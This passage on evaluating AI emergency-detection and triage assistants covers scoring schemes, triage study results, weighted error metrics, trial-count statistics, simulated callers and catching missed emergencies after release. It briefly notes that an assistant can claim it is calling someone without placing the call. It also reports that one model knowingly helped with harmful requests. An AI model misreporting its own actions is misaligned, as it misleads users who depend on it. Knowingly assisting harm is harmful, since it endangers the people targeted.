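Free-text answers need a fixed scoring scheme. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* sorts answers into ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. If the assistant can make calls, the software's log is better evidence than the assistant's words, because it can say "I'm ringing your daughter" without placing a call.

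When the assistant only gives advice, the result depends on what the person does with it. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a trial in which people judged medical cases before and after using ChatGPT. Their overall accuracy barely changed (54.8% before, 54.2% after), and they got worse at recognising problems they could treat at home. Testing with real people can show when an answer that sounds safe leaves them confused.

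*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) shows why a test should score understanding and behaviour separately. The researchers paired 2,902 short first-person videos, like those from smart glasses, with harmful spoken requests, such as asking where to hide a camera to film someone secretly. They recorded whether each model refused, and separately asked it what the user intended and who might get hurt.

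Gemini 3 Flash understood the harm and refused in 35% of the requests, and understood it but still helped in another 36%. It refused 7% without understanding the harm, and neither understood nor refused the remaining 22%. In an emergency test, an assistant that asks "Are you all right?" because it mistook a coat for a body would belong with the 7%, since it did the right thing for a reason that won't work in the next case.

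The models were also worst at recognising danger to the user. Gemini recognised the danger in 47% of the requests that could harm the person wearing the camera, and in 84% of those that could harm someone else in view. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to oneself as a personal choice. The study covers harmful requests, not accidents or collapses, but this gap is a good reason to report results separately for danger to the speaker and danger to others.

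### When a dangerous error looks minor

Speech tests often use F1, which combines the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its alarms that are right. It gives every error the same weight. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tried to correct this for air traffic control, where a wrong altitude matters far more than a wrong greeting. Forty controllers rated how serious different mistakes were, and the researchers used the ratings to give each piece of information a weight w. They scored each instruction as

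score = exp(Σ w log(0.00001 + m) / Σ w)

where m is 1 if the model got that piece right and 0 if it didn't. This is a weighted geometric mean, so one important error drags down the whole score. When a model turned "descend flight level 240" into 250, an ordinary weighted average gave it 0.68 and this formula gave it 0.02. Across 200 outputs, the new score followed controllers' ratings more closely than F1 did, with a correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.44.

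Chang and colleagues also tested whether models could judge danger. Pilots repeat instructions back to the controller, and the models rated the risk in 1,000 such replies, 700 of which contained an error. GPT-4o-mini rated the risk too low in 45.9% of replies and Qwen-Plus in 4.9% (the "dangerous downgrade rate"), although the two had almost identical scores for extracting information from instructions.

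GPT-4o-mini underrated 45.9% of all replies, but this understates the problem because a reply with no error can't be underrated. Among the 700 faulty replies, its rate was 66%. Emergencies are rare at home, so a rate based on all situations would always look tiny, and the developer should calculate it from real emergencies only. A low underrating rate isn't enough by itself. Llama 3.1 8B underrated only 3.1% of the replies but put just 24% at the right level, apparently because it overrated most of them.

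### What to measure

A developer should report at least these measures:

- Miss rate: the share of real emergencies that the assistant misses.
- False-escalation rate: the share of harmless situations in which it escalates, together with the base rate and the resulting number of needless escalations per home per year.
- Expected cost: the average harm from all its responses at that base rate.
- Time to help: the time from the first sign of danger until someone who can help knows about it, including the slowest cases as well as the median.
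- Questions per real emergency: how often it bothers people for each emergency it meets.
- Group gaps: differences in all of these between accents, ages and other groups.

Accuracy and F1 can both rank assistants in the wrong order. The table compares three invented assistants over a million situations, of which 100 are emergencies, using the earlier table of harms. Silent never responds, Caller rings the emergency services in 50 emergencies and 50 harmless situations, and Asker asks a question in 95 emergencies and 5,000 harmless situations.

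| | Silent | Caller | Asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.50% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Miss rate | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Questions per real emergency | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Total harm | 100,000 | 55,500 | 19,500 |

Asker does by far the least harm but has the lowest accuracy and a very low F1. Both measures count a needless question as an error equal to a missed overdose. If the developer counted only calls as alarms, Asker's F1 would fall to zero, the same as Silent's. But if each needless question did 10 units of harm instead of 1, Asker's total would be 64,500 and Caller would do less harm.

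### How many trials are enough?

If an assistant's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses nothing in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence in a one-sided test:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an assistant recognizes the emergency in all 300 test trials, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one emergency in 100. With no misses in n trials, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. If the assistant misses one, the developer needs about 473 trials to support the same claim.

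A good assistant can easily fail such a test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. A developer who wants to show a rate below 1% should therefore decide in advance to run more trials and allow a few misses, rather than add trials after seeing the results.

The same calculation works for failures. If a system fails five times out of five, its true failure rate is probably above 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Each system in the realtime voice study closed the crying caller's case in all five runs, which is strong evidence of a problem but doesn't show that it happens every time.

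All these figures assume that the trials are independent, and repeating one case many times breaks that assumption. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* reports that models using its default prompt recognised 100% of emergencies, with a 95% interval of 98.2% to 100%. That interval would be reasonable for about 200 separate emergencies, but the models were tested repeatedly on only two. Similarly, ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses to textbook emergencies came from four conditions. If each condition counts as one trial, the result is compatible with failing on up to 53% of such conditions.

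In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The interval for that rate was 1.8% to 15.9%, after allowing for repeated use of the same cases and chatbots. Treating the responses as independent would have given an interval that was too narrow, about 4% to 8%. The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify the errors, since it was "high" for all 23.

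Comparing groups takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 430 emergencies for each accent. These should come from many speakers, because one person's voice can't represent an accent. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated urgency for 17% of Black patients and 14% of white patients. The difference was not significant, but this doesn't show that the service treats both groups equally, because the data were compatible with anything from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them.

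Measuring needless calls requires a different kind of trial, one that covers long stretches of ordinary life. To show that an assistant makes fewer than one needless ambulance call per thousand homes a year, a developer would need about 3,000 home-years without one. The assistant could log calls instead of placing them, but someone would have to check the alarming cases promptly, since it would be wrong to detect a real emergency and only log it.

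### Simulated callers and real recordings

Simulated callers make the fourth stage possible without putting anyone in danger. TriageSim gives one model the full medical record but gives the model playing the patient only the complaint, the pain level and a personality to act out. The nurse must ask questions to learn more. An emergency test could withhold information in the same way and include callers who deny an overdose, fall silent after one answer or can't talk because a violent partner is listening.

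A language model playing a caller may be more coherent and cooperative than a frightened person. Srirag and colleagues could make simulated patients hesitate and repeat themselves more, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was only 0.57. Fixed scripts make it easier to compare assistants, while a simulator can respond to an unexpected question. A developer could use scripts for the main score and simulated callers to search for new failures. The caller and the assistant should use different models, as in TriageSim, because a model may be unusually good at interpreting its own phrasing.

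Synthetic speech is good enough for some early tests. Wang and colleagues had three adults record scripts from four tasks, and the models' average scores on these recordings were within 3.2 points of their averages on synthetic speech. But the adults were reading from scripts, and nobody knows whether the result holds for someone who is terrified or losing consciousness.

Real emergency recordings could answer that, but Srirag and colleagues note that privacy rules and other regulations make them scarce. Using them also raises an ethical problem, because someone calling about a dying relative can't give considered consent to research, and the relative can't consent at all. Removing names doesn't make a recording anonymous, because people may recognise the voice. Voices can also reveal personal details. In one VoxSafeBench task, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified speakers' income group from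 their voice 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

A reasonable approach is to ask callers or their families for permission later, let them withdraw it, and keep the recordings in a secure place where researchers can run tests without taking copies. The reviewers who listen to the recordings will also need support. Staged recordings in volunteers' homes avoid many of these problems, provided everyone present agrees and the test calls go to a mock dispatch centre.

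### Finding misses after release

After release, a developer will hear about false escalations much more often than missed emergencies, because a needless ambulance leaves a dispatch record and probably an angry customer. When the assistant misses an overdose, the log entry looks like any other evening dose, and the person may have died or may never learn that the assistant could have helped. Fewer complaints could therefore mean that the assistant has improved or that it has stopped responding to possible emergencies.

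Random checks won't find many misses. Asker missed five emergencies among nearly 995,000 situations in which it stayed silent. Someone who reviewed 1,000 of those situations at random would have about a one in 200 chance of finding any of the five. Reviewing the situations with the highest estimated danger is more efficient, but it would overlook an overdose that the recogniser transcribed as "I took all the bills".

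The developer needs evidence from outside the assistant to find emergencies it missed. With users' permission, the developer could check whether anyone in the home called an ambulance in the few hours after the assistant carried on as normal, or compare the assistant's logs with hospital records. It could also make it easy for users and relatives to report a missed emergency.

Comparing two sources, such as user reports and ambulance records, can give a rough estimate of how many missed emergencies appear in neither. Suppose users report 40 misses, ambulance records show 30, and six appear in both. Users then reported a fifth of the misses in the ambulance records. If the sources are independent, users also reported about a fifth of all misses, so the total is about 200, of which the developer has found only 64. The true total could well be higher, because people who recover are more likely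 to appear in both sources than people who die alone.

Staged tests can continue after release. Volunteers could play a recording of a fall or a partly audible sentence at an agreed time, which tests the assistant with their own room, microphone and television. Since the developer knows about every staged emergency, it can count how many the assistant misses.

The whole test needs repeating whenever the model changes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, newer versions recognised more emergencies than older ones for Claude Sonnet, fewer for Gemini Pro and the same number for GPT-5. Each chatbot was tested on only 28 emergencies, and the changes for Claude and Gemini amounted to one or two cases, far too few to show whether an update had made either safer. Each repeat should combine the old cases with some that the developer has never used, because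 if developers keep adjusting an assistant to the same recordings, it will improve on those whether or not it improves in real use.
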